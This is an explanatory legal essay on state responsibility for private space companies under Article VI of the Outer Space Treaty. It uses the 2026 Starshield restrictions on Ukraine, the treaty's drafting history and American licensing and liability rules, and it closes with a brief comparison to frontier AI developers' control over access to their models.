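# State responsibility for private space companies under the Outer Space Treaty, and what Starlink shows for frontier AI developers

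## What the Outer Space Treaty says about private companies, and why Starlink tests it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the founding agreement of space law. Most of its articles concern what states themselves may do in space. For example, they may not put nuclear weapons in orbit, claim territory on the Moon or build military bases there. Article VI also covers private companies. It makes each state responsible to other states for what its companies do in space, and requires it to license and supervise them. When diplomats negotiated the treaty, private companies did very little in space. Now one American company, SpaceX, runs the largest satellite network in history for Starlink, its commercial internet service, which both households and armies use. SpaceX counted about 9,600 Starlink satellites in low Earth orbit at the end of March 2026.

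Ukraine has one of those armies. On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, its drones in the war with Russia began to lose their satellite link whenever they flew fast. The link came from Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military customers, which uses the Starlink network. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, cited two US officials and a Western official who traced the order to the White House but did not say who there had given it. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else in the administration had. The White House blamed a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). SpaceX gave Reuters no comment, but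 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. When limits appeared again in November, SpaceX told Ukraine that the cause was a technical issue, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026).

The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's activities in space, but nobody in the US government or at the company would name the person who had cut back a wartime partner's communications. Like every earlier dispute over Starlink, this one raises the questions of who made the decision and whether the treaty made any state answer for it.

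### The rule in Article VI

The treaty, reprinted in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs collection *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a "non-governmental entity" carries them out. States must also ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. Private activities require authorization and continuing supervision by "the appropriate State Party". Authorization is permission before the activity starts, usually in the form of a licence, and supervision continues for as long as the activity lasts. The treaty contains no test for identifying the appropriate state, but this matters little for SpaceX, a Texas corporation that launches from American soil.

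Governments are much better at authorizing space activities than at supervising them, if Moriba Jah, a specialist in tracking objects in orbit, is right. *Authorization of Space Activities* presents comments by Aoki, Jah and Hobe on what Article VI demands. Jah, the most pessimistic of the three, says that no government can supervise continuously and that the growing number of satellites makes the task harder. Jah wants states to refuse authorization to any operator that does not provide the data needed to supervise it. The claim that governments cannot supervise continuously is an expert's assertion, not backed by a survey of regulators, and Jah's main concern is what satellites do in orbit. A company's choice of whom to serve from orbit is even harder for a regulator to monitor, because telescopes and radar cannot detect it.

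### The ordinary rule: a state does not answer for private conduct

Outside space law, a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. If a French building firm cheats a customer in Brazil, Brazil has no claim against France. The standard statement of the rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a record of customary law, which binds states through their own consistent practice. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating a person's or a company's conduct as the state's own, and private conduct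 normally does not meet this condition.

Two exceptions matter most for a company like SpaceX. Article 8 of the Commission's text covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct at issue. That link to the specific conduct is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court declined to attribute their abuses to the United States, because general support and influence did not prove that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same logic, a company's conduct is not attributable to a government just because the government licenses the company, buys from it or even owns it. There must be proof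 that the government instructed the company to carry out the particular act, or directed or controlled the company in doing so.

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. The usual example is the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. The court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and from that point the court treated the militants as agents of the state. A government does not make a company's act its own merely by saying it is pleased with it.

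The dispute over who gave the October order matters legally. If the officials who spoke to Reuters were right that a message went from the White House to the Pentagon and on to SpaceX, the order was itself an act of the US government, and SpaceX carried it out on a state's instructions. The ordinary rules would then attribute the limit to the United States without relying on the Outer Space Treaty. If SpaceX acted alone, the ordinary rules would not attribute the limit to any state, and Ukraine would need a stronger rule, for which Article VI is the obvious candidate. In either case, Ukraine would also have to identify an obligation that the United States had breached.

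Lawyers disagree about how much stronger Article VI is than the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor, sets out two readings in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). On the traditional reading, which Nelson finds consistent with state practice, "national activities" are the space activities of a state's nationals. The state then answers for a private satellite operator much as it would for its own space agency, and nobody has to prove that the state instructed or controlled the operator. On the rival reading, "national activities" are activities of the nation, meaning those that the ordinary rules already attribute to the state. The state only has to authorize and supervise other private space activities.

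Nelson considers both readings arguable and expects them to produce similar results. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and a state that fails to notice a company's breach has failed to supervise. This reasoning works well where the treaty contains a clear prohibition, but less well when a company abruptly limits a service it is licensed to provide, since no article of the treaty mentions such conduct. Under the traditional reading, another state could at least treat the company's act as an American one, while under the rival reading it would have to look for a fault in American oversight.

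### Responsibility, liability and due diligence

Space law distinguishes between being responsible and being liable, although everyday English uses the two words almost interchangeably. Much of the confusion about Starlink comes from treating them as the same.

State responsibility is a state's duty to answer to other states for breaking international law, by stopping the breach and repairing the harm. The International Law Commission says it arises "exclusively from a wrongful act". Nelson, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, gives the example of a state that authorizes an arms manufacturer to test weapons on the Moon. Article IV of the treaty forbids such tests, so other states may demand that they stop even if they cause no injury or damage.

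International liability is a duty to pay for damage, and in space law it can arise even when nobody has broken a rule. If a licensed rocket flies exactly as planned but a spent stage falls through the roof of a farmhouse in another country, the launching state owes compensation under Article VII of the treaty. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or has territory or a facility that the launch uses, so several states can be liable for the same damage. Article VII is a poor fit for a Starlink terminal losing service in Ukraine, because it concerns damage "by such object or its component parts" and a loss of service involves no falling object.

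Due diligence is a different standard, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from private conduct it can control. A state that regulated sensibly and enforced its rules has met this duty even if a company causes harm anyway. The clearest recent statement of the duty came in July 2025, in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change. In the passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court held that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The state is then responsible for its own failure to regulate, while the emissions remain the companies' conduct. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, makes the same distinction and notes that such opinions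 are not directly enforceable, although other courts give them great weight.

Due diligence therefore covers some private conduct that attribution does not, but the complaining state must show what a reasonable government would have done and that the government in question did less. Under the traditional reading of Article VI, the complaining state doesn't have to show either.

### How SpaceX grants, limits and withdraws Starlink service

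Starlink's satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up, far below traditional communications satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Each one crosses a user's sky in minutes, so the network constantly switches the user from one satellite to the next. The user needs a terminal, which is a flat antenna unit that fits on a roof, a truck or a large drone. The terminal sends data up to a satellite, which passes it down to a ground station with a fibre connection to the internet. Satellites can also relay data to one another by laser until it reaches one within sight of a ground station. A user can therefore get online in a country that has no ground station and whose government doesn't want one. The connection doesn't rely on a local cable that the government could cut, though the government can still seize terminals and jam signals.

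A terminal does not work until the network accepts it, and SpaceX runs the network. The company can therefore control service in several ways, all through software.

The bluntest method is to act on individual terminals. Each has its own identity in SpaceX's systems, and the company can enable or disable it remotely. SpaceX can use this to cut off a customer who stops paying, or a soldier with a smuggled terminal if somebody can tell the company which terminals are legitimate.

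SpaceX can also control service by location. Each terminal finds its position by satellite navigation, and the network divides its coverage into small cells. This lets SpaceX serve one area and refuse the next, a practice engineers call geofencing. SpaceX sets the boundary on a digital map and can change it without physically altering any satellite. In peacetime the boundary mostly follows national borders and the licences each country has issued. In a war it may have to follow a front that moves every week, and if it lags by a few kilometres, troops who have just advanced can lose service.

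SpaceX can also limit service by speed. A speed cap disconnects a fast drone but leaves a dugout or a slow truck connected, so SpaceX can restrict one military use without ending the service. The October 2026 cap was 100 miles an hour, about 160 kilometres an hour. It applied only to the Starshield package, not to ordinary civilian terminals, according to h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report. If that is right, SpaceX can limit one class of customer without limiting others on the same battlefield.

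All of these changes are quick and reversible, and from the outside a deliberate restriction can look just like a fault, because the customer loses the connection either way. A cap at a round number that affects a single service package looks more like a setting than a breakdown, but a setting can also be a mistake. Only people with access to SpaceX's systems or to the orders it received could tell whether the restriction was deliberate.

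SpaceX holds these controls, and within SpaceX, Musk does. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of the company's sale of shares to the public, put Musk's expected voting power after the sale at about 82.4%, enough to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Control is less clear for Starshield, a name that covers more than one thing. The company's prospectus describes "a secure, dedicated satellite network" for US government customers, in a passage that Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) quotes, whereas the service that The Straits Times describes has the ordinary Starlink constellation as its backbone. Musk said in October that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems and so decides how customers may use them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Ukraine's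 president was publicly blaming the slowdown on political will, but his account agrees with what the unnamed officials told Reuters. On his account, SpaceX can change a Starshield setting, but the government has the authority to decide what the setting should be. With ordinary Starlink service, SpaceX has both kinds of control.

### Why the same question arises for frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can admit, restrict or refuse a customer much as SpaceX can with a Starlink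 terminal. SpaceX now both operates Starlink and develops frontier AI, having acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026.

No treaty makes states responsible for the activities of frontier AI developers in the way Article VI does for those of space companies. A foreign government that built its defences or public services on an American AI model would depend on a private company for a capability it could not quickly replace, much as Ukraine did in October. If the service changed overnight, that government would want to know who had made the decision and which state, if any, was responsible for it.

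## 1962 to 1967: how states came to answer for private activity in space

### From a Soviet ban to a compromise

The legal subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space opened its first session in Geneva on 28 May 1962. Its members had agreed to proceed without votes, which in practice let either superpower block a text. The Soviet delegation proposed a declaration of nine principles, which the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962) reproduces in full. Some, such as the principle that no state may claim sovereignty in space, caused little trouble. But the seventh reserved every kind of space activity "solely and exclusively" to states, and the eighth condemned satellites that gathered intelligence over foreign territory. The United States was already flying such satellites.

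In *The Origins of Authorisation*, Frans von der Dunk (2011) argues that communist ideology made the Soviet Union hostile to private activity in space, and that the strategic importance of space increased this hostility. The United States wanted the law to allow for private companies, although American officials did not expect entrepreneurs to reach orbit soon.

In the summer of 1962, the private enterprise in space that American diplomats were defending consisted of an experimental satellite and a closely regulated corporation. The subcommittee's report is dated 9 July 1962. The next day NASA launched Telstar 1, a communications satellite that the telephone company AT&T had built and paid for. Within two weeks it was carrying live television across the Atlantic. The Soviet principle would have barred AT&T from operating it. In August Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which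 created a private corporation, Comsat, to run the American share of a global satellite system. Investors and telephone companies were to own Comsat, but the president appointed some of its directors and federal agencies regulated it. Von der Dunk calls it a government-driven monopoly.

State responsibility was therefore easy for Washington to concede, and its diplomats had already offered part of it. In Geneva they proposed that the states responsible for a launch should pay for any injury or damage it caused, without proof of fault. In December 1962 they went further. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power satellites, quotes an American draft under which a launcher would "bear international responsibility for the launching". The superpowers disagreed much more about who could operate in space than about whether states should answer for what was done there.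 But the American wording covered the launch and the harm a vehicle might do on the ground or in the air, not what a company might do with a satellite for years afterwards.

The first session ended without agreement on any proposal. In the summer of 1963, State Department officials Cleveland and Meeker urged Secretary of State Dean Rusk to try Moscow again (*Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, 1963). They thought the nuclear test ban talks and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China had improved the odds of agreement. They also worried that the committee's Austrian chairman might otherwise propose compromises that did not suit the United States. Rusk agreed. Scholars also supported requiring a state's authority for every launch. The Institute of International Law (1963), a private association of international lawyers, proposed this rule, which would have allowed private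 launches with government permission.

On 13 December 1963, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles that included elements of the American paper. Its fifth principle made states responsible for national activities in space, whoever carried them out, and required private operators to have authorization and continuing supervision from "the State concerned". The declaration omitted the Soviet clauses reserving space to states and opposing spy satellites. Von der Dunk sums up the bargain as "private activity but public responsibility".

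The Soviet Union gained a government to complain to whenever a foreign company misbehaved in space. Nelson, on Völkerrechtsblog, quotes the Soviet lawyers Zhukov and Kolosov, who later explained that letting companies into space was a state's internal affair. They cared that the Soviet Union should deal with other states and not with "private businessmen". The United States gained the right to let companies operate in space and could keep its economic system as it was. Nelson calls the outcome "Khrushchev's last laugh", because the United States became responsible for every American private venture in space as if it were a government activity. That phrase seems to overstate Khrushchev's success a little, since his diplomats had asked for a ban on private activity and did not get one.

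### From declaration to treaty

A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. In December 1965 the Assembly asked the committee to consider a binding agreement, and the following July both superpowers brought drafts to Geneva. The American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies and had nothing like Article VI. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space and kept the compromise of 1963. Nelson's account of what followed relies on Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, two NASA lawyers of the time. The American delegate asked to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", the Soviet delegate accepted, and debate on the article's first two sentences ended.

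The United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) records that a working group approved Article VI on 1 August. The delegates argued far longer over a Soviet demand for equal access to tracking stations. They said so little about what Article VI meant that lawyers now have to interpret it mostly from its wording and the bargain of 1963.

The August text referred to "the State concerned", which the final version changed to "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". According to Paul Dembling (1997), who had served on the American delegation, agreement among the committee's 28 members was announced on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the treaty on 19 December. The United Nations record of the subcommittee's next session shows that the American delegate called the treaty's signing in January 1967 "a magnificent achievement". The treaty entered into force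 that October, as *SPS International Agreements* notes.

### Article VI, clause by clause

Article VI has three sentences, and the drafters defined none of the important terms in them. The first sentence makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space". Von der Dunk found lawyers divided over which activities these are. Some think they are the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others think they are the activities in which the state counts as a launching state, so that responsibility and liability fall on the same government. A problem with the second view is that when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, its home state may have had no part in the launch, and so would not be responsible for what the company did with the satellite.

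Von der Dunk is more sympathetic to a test of jurisdiction, meaning a state's legal power over the activity. A state may have that power because the operator works from its territory or is its national, or because the satellite is on its register. Several states can pass the test at once, but von der Dunk does not regard this as a serious problem, since international law routinely deals with overlapping jurisdiction. The Moon Agreement of 1979 supports this approach by referring to entities under a state's jurisdiction, but few states have joined it. In *Scoping National Space Law* (2019), von der Dunk later turned to states' own space laws for a more precise answer.

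The phrase "in outer space" is no clearer. People on the ground run almost every satellite, and the drafters did not say where activity in space ends and an ordinary telecommunications business begins. Von der Dunk treats satellite communication and its consequences as covered by the article. A lawyer seeking to limit the article could reply that a decision about a customer's account is made in an office, not in space.

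The American change to "non-governmental entities" widened the clause, because an unincorporated association is an entity but not a body corporate. It remains open whether one person acting alone is an entity, and what nationality a company has if it registers in one country, has its headquarters in another and belongs to shareholders in a third. Lawyers also have to decide whether a mixed body like Comsat is governmental or non-governmental. This may not matter for the first sentence, which makes states responsible for national activities by both kinds of body, but it matters for the second, which applies only to non-governmental entities.

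The rest of the first sentence makes states responsible for "assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity" with the treaty. This duty covers the bans on orbiting nuclear weapons and claiming territory, and also Article III, which requires states to follow international law, including the UN Charter, when they use space. But the drafters did not explain whether a state must guarantee that its companies conform or only make a proper effort.

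The second sentence requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. *NewSpace*, Katja Grünfeld's 2022 article on private satellites in war, examined how national laws apply these requirements. States normally authorize the launch, operation and return of a space object. They generally take "operation" to mean steering the satellite safely, and pay little attention to its service or customers. Supervision usually means regular reports or inspections, particularly if the operator wants to modify the activity, but the laws seldom explain what counts as a modification. A regulator could fully comply with such a law without ever asking whom a satellite serves. In the comments by Aoki and colleagues, Aoki's view is that these gaps don't protect a government, because a company's home state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act the company commits in space,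 whatever the national space law contains.

The change from "the State concerned" to "the appropriate State Party" made the second sentence harder to apply. Von der Dunk thinks the older phrase pointed fairly plainly to a state that was responsible under the first sentence. The new one, with its singular "the", suggests that somebody must choose among the responsible states. Lawyers have variously proposed the state that registered the satellite, the operator's home state, and every state involved in the activity. Most, according to Grünfeld, accept a state with some kind of jurisdiction over the operator or the activity. In practice, governments decide for themselves that they are the appropriate state, sometimes for different parts of the same business. For example, the United States authorized the launch of Starlink's satellites, while Brazil's telecommunications regulator authorized the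 service in Brazil.

The third sentence makes an international organization that operates in space share responsibility with those of its members that have joined the treaty. Britain was then building rockets and satellites jointly with its European neighbours, and its delegate complained that the sentence was "of uncertain effect", according to the United Nations record of 4 August 1966. An organization could not join the treaty, so it was unclear how it could have obligations under it. Britain proposed letting an organization formally accept the treaty and then have almost the same rights and duties as a state. The drafters kept the sentence and added Article XIII, which leaves the member states to resolve practical questions either with the organization or among themselves.

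### Two readings of the same words

No international court has decided whether Article VI treats private space activity as the state's own, which is the traditional reading, or normally makes the state answer only for authorizing and supervising it poorly.

The space lawyer Bin Cheng is the best-known defender of the traditional reading. His argument rests on the word "and" in the treaty, which makes states responsible for national activities "and for assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. If a state had to answer only for poor oversight, the second part of that provision would be enough and the first would be redundant. Cheng also thought it pointless to mention non-governmental entities if the drafters meant only conduct that the ordinary rules already attribute to the state. Grünfeld reports that this reading has the wider support among scholars, and counts von der Dunk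 and Hobe among its supporters. Some supporters add that space activity is dangerous enough to justify a stricter rule than usual.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, objects that lawyers should begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in their context, and he thinks "national activities" ordinarily means "activities of the nation". Article II bans "national appropriation" of territory in space, which lawyers often take to mean appropriation by a state. Steven Bartz, another critic whom Nelson discusses, notes that the sentence on authorization and supervision omits the word "national". He infers that the drafters gave states full responsibility for governmental activities and only a procedural duty towards private ones. The jurists Arangio-Ruiz and Marchisio, whom Grünfeld cites, also regard Article VI as a due diligence rule.

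Both sides rely on Article IX, which requires a state to consult others before a potentially harmful activity "planned by it or its nationals". Supporters of the traditional reading argue that the treaty is concerned with both states and their nationals, because Article IX names both. Their opponents answer that Article VI does not use the word "nationals", and that the drafters would have included it, as they did in Article IX, if they had meant it.

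The drafting history favours the traditional reading, though not decisively. The Soviet Union gave up a complete ban on private activity, and it is hard to believe that it wanted only a promise of licensing in return. But states overturning the ordinary rule on private conduct might be expected to discuss it, and in 1966 they barely did. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard guide to interpretation, also makes drafting history secondary to the text. Nelson suggests that the superpowers may have left the wording vague on purpose, so that each could sign it and read it differently.

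State practice also supports this reading, but less strongly than it seems to. Many national space laws cover activities on the state's territory and activities by its nationals abroad, as we would expect if governments thought they had to answer for all of them. But a government that accepted the rival reading would also need a licensing law, because the second sentence of Article VI requires one. Stronger evidence would be a state admitting that a company's actions had put it in breach of the treaty even though it had supervised the company properly. Neither Nelson nor Grünfeld cites such a case.

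Each reading has a consequence that its supporters may not like. If Schmeichel and Bartz are right, the duty to assure conformity does not extend to purely private activities, even though companies now carry out most launches. Nelson thinks the duty to authorize and supervise largely closes this loophole. Under the traditional reading, a company's acts count as its state's acts. Nelson, drawing on the legal scholar M.J. Durkee, says they may therefore also count as state practice, from which customary law develops. A company could then announce a legal rule and act on it, and its government would accept the rule by staying silent.

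### A breach that divides the readings

Suppose Norway licenses a company to refuel its own satellites in orbit. The regulator approves the flight plans, receives position data every day and inspects the control room. The company's managers then send their spacecraft to within a few metres of a Japanese weather satellite to photograph its instruments, and they feed the regulator false data to hide the manoeuvre. Japan's operators fear a collision and shut down the satellite's observations for a day. Nothing is damaged, so the rules on liability do not help Japan. It relies on Article IX, under which states must conduct "all their activities in outer space" with due regard for the interests of others.

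Under the traditional reading, the manoeuvre counts as Norway's, and Norway has breached Article IX. Norway must make sure the company stops, and it owes Japan reparation, which might be no more than a formal apology. Japan has to prove what the company did and that this was a Norwegian activity. It doesn't matter how well the regulator did its work.

Under the rival reading, the manoeuvre is the company's act, not Norway's. Japan could hold Norway responsible only by showing a fault in its oversight, and on these facts there is none, because Norway authorized a lawful business and supervised it competently. Norway would be at fault only if it learned of the deception and did nothing.

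Japan could still make Nelson's argument that a state which misses a breach has failed to supervise. That argument would succeed if "continuing supervision" required Norway to detect every breach, but fail if it required only reasonable oversight. The less supervision the second sentence of Article VI requires, the more a foreign government has to rely on the traditional reading of the first sentence.

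## 1967 to 2021: licences, liability and registers

The Outer Space Treaty made governments responsible for private space activity but gave them no procedure for overseeing it. Over the next half century, states agreed on two conventions, one on compensation for damage and one on registering satellites, and many passed their own licensing laws. The United States divided licensing among three agencies. By 2021, American regulators had approved thousands of Starlink satellites, but no agency was responsible for considering whom SpaceX would serve in a war.

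### Compensation for damage

The treaty's brief Article VII already made launching states liable for damage, but it mentions neither fault nor a wrongful act. The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Liability for Damages* calls the relationship between Articles VI and VII unclear.

States set out the details in the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention. A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can avoid liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. When one state's satellite hits another's in orbit, the first state is liable only if it,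 or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

*Mega-constellations and International Law* (Byers and Boley, 2023) explains why fault in orbit is hard to prove. No binding international rules cover the design and operation of satellites, so a claimant has to argue from voluntary guidelines and from what other operators do. One guideline allows 25 years for removing a dead satellite from orbit. It is unclear whether a company that follows it is at fault if its satellite runs out of fuel and hits something in the meantime. In February 2009 a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with and destroyed a working satellite of the American company Iridium, and no claim under the convention is known to have followed.

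The convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. Byers and Boley leave open whether a country that lost its only imaging satellite in a collision could also recover the cost of buying pictures elsewhere.

The launching state owes compensation even when a private company owns the satellite, and it remains liable if the satellite is sold to a foreign buyer. If there are several launching states, the claimant can demand the full sum from any of them. The convention sets no cap on compensation. If a year of negotiation fails to settle the claim, either side can require a three-member commission to hear it, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound.

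### Cosmos 954

Byers and Boley know of only one claim under the convention, which concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet government satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that day to expect insignificant local pollution at most. Search teams then found that all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some at lethal levels.

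According to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada spent C$13,970,143.66 on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70. The claim excluded staff and equipment costs that Canada would have had anyway, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of the full cost, without expressly admitting liability.

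Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was damage to property, though its claim did not rest on any injury or wrecked building. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion violated its sovereignty. The lump-sum settlement left both arguments undecided. The case is also a poor test of how states answer for companies, since the satellite belonged to the Soviet state.

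### A launch accident in dollars

The convention makes the launching state liable for damage caused by private launches, so most spacefaring states require launch companies to carry insurance. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, sets the amount based on the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it can reasonably expect from the launch. Under *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, published in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the estimate excludes harm to the public with a probability below one in ten million. The FAA cannot require more than $500 million of insurance for third-party claims, or $100 million for damage to government property.

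It often requires much less. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Falcon 9 launches from Kennedy Space Center set third-party cover at $53 million for a group of Starlink missions, or $160 million if the booster flew back to land. The FAA says SpaceX had to move to a licence under newer rules by 9 March 2026, so the amounts for current flights may differ.

The US government may pay up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, beyond the required insurance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put this at $3.1 billion in 2017, which is roughly $4 billion in 2026 after inflation.

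Suppose a Falcon 9 carrying Starlink satellites fails, and its upper stage falls on a port in Spain. The victims sue SpaceX in an American court and win $5 billion for deaths, injuries and destroyed property. If the FAA had required $160 million of insurance, the bill would divide like this:

| Part of the bill | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the required insurance | $160 million | SpaceX's insurers |
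| Up to the federal ceiling | About $4 billion | The US government, if Congress provides the money |
| Anything above that | About $840 million | SpaceX |

SpaceX could buy extra insurance for the last part, but federal law doesn't require it, as Cackley, a GAO official, told Congress.

The government's share is not guaranteed. The statute allows payment only if Congress has already appropriated the money or passes a law to provide it (PolicyRisk, *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a copy of the statute as it stood in April 2026). Once a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018), a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, notes that Congress would still decide whether to pay at all. The government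 also won't pay for a company's wilful misconduct. The scheme covers licence applications received by the end of September 2028. SpaceNews attributed this extension to the defence bill of December 2024.

Spain could instead bring a claim against the United States under the Liability Convention, though not for damage for which the victims were already seeking compensation in American courts. The United States would then owe full compensation without proof of fault, whatever Congress decided about SpaceX. It could try to recover some of the money from the company, because the FAA's rules leave a licensee ultimately responsible for the government's losses, with exceptions including the share the government has agreed to cover.

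The required insurance normally ends thirty days after the satellites separate from the rocket, while the launching state's liability has no time limit. If a piece of one of those satellites killed someone in Spain five years later, the United States would still be liable, but the launch insurance would have expired.

### Registers

A state that wants compensation has to know whose object caused the damage. The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975, therefore requires a launching state to enter each object in a national register and report it to the United Nations. The report includes the launching states, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". If a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its property, other members must help as far as they can, particularly those with tracking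 equipment.

The register contains little information about how anyone uses a satellite. American entries have long used a stock description that fits weather and communications satellites equally well. The convention does not require states to report a satellite's customers or any change in its use. SpaceX could use the same satellite to provide internet to a household one day and an artillery unit the next, and the United States would not have to update its entry.

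### Three American agencies

Congress made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing commercial launches in 1984, and the FAA now issues the licences. Anyone who launches from the United States needs one, as does an American who launches from another country. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists five parts of the FAA's evaluation: public safety, national security and foreign policy, the payload, insurance, and the environment. The FAA gives the most attention to safety. The same process applies to spacecraft that return to Earth.

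The FAA's payload review does not consider the purpose of communications satellites such as Starlink's, because the FAA does not review payloads that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Commerce Department regulates. The FAA's role also ends early. Under the 2024 licence, a flight was over once SpaceX had last exercised control over the rocket, including to make safe any stage left in orbit.

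The FCC licenses private satellites because they use radio. It examines their frequencies and the risk of interference with other networks, and since 2004 it has required plans for limiting debris. Competitors can object, and the commission then decides whether granting the licence serves the public interest. In 2022 it adopted a rule requiring American operators to remove dead satellites from low orbit within five years. The following year it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in a lower disposal orbit than it had promised. The FCC was clearly supervising an operator it had already authorized, although the fine was small for a company of that size.

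The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, licenses private satellites that take pictures of the Earth. In March 2018 SpaceX cut off live video from a Falcon 9 upper stage because NOAA had decided the onboard camera needed a licence. New rules in 2020 exempted cameras that companies use mainly to check their own spacecraft. NOAA has little role in regulating Starlink, because the network provides internet access rather than pictures.

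### Swarm launches after a refusal

In 2017 the American start-up Swarm Technologies asked the FCC for permission to test four communications satellites, each ten centimetres square and less than three centimetres thick. The FCC refused that December because such small objects might be hard to track and therefore hard for other operators to avoid. Swarm launched the satellites anyway on an Indian government rocket on 12 January 2018. The FAA does not license Indian government launches, so it had no chance to stop this one.

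The FCC investigated and found that Swarm had made other unauthorized radio transmissions. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000 and to report its launch plans to the FCC for three years. One commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, doubted that the penalty would deter others, but thought the bad publicity might. In 2019 the FCC licensed Swarm to operate 150 satellites, and in 2021 SpaceX bought the company.

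American law required authorization, as Article VI demands. The regulator refused it and fined Swarm for launching anyway, but the satellites still reached orbit. If one had hit a Japanese spacecraft, the United States would have been responsible, on the traditional reading of Article VI, for an activity it had expressly forbidden. On the rival reading, it could have cited the refusal and the fine as evidence of proper oversight. India was also a launching state, because the rocket flew from its territory. If a Swarm satellite had caused damage on the ground in a third country, India could have had to pay for it, although it was the American regulator that had judged the satellites unsafe.

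### Activities that no agency clearly regulates

No American agency has clear authority over the whole of a mission in some newer space businesses: repairing another company's satellite, running a private space station or mining the Moon. Article VI still requires the United States to authorize and supervise all three. In 2016 the FAA used its payload review to approve a Moon landing planned by the company Moon Express, but said that later missions might need new legal authority. Payload review also happens before launch, so it does not provide continuing supervision. In 2023 the White House and House Republicans proposed rival licensing systems, and neither became law.

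President Trump returned to the problem in an executive order on 13 August 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a way of authorizing individual missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. Its main aim was faster approvals for companies, and it also required agencies to speed up launch licensing and environmental reviews. An executive order cannot give a department licensing powers that Congress has not granted, so a complete solution needs legislation.

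Later rule changes mostly concerned businesses that already had a regulator. In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing its satellite rules with a faster licensing process. In March 2026 the FAA completed a five-year move to a single set of launch rules. Under these rules, one licence can cover several launch sites and versions of a rocket.

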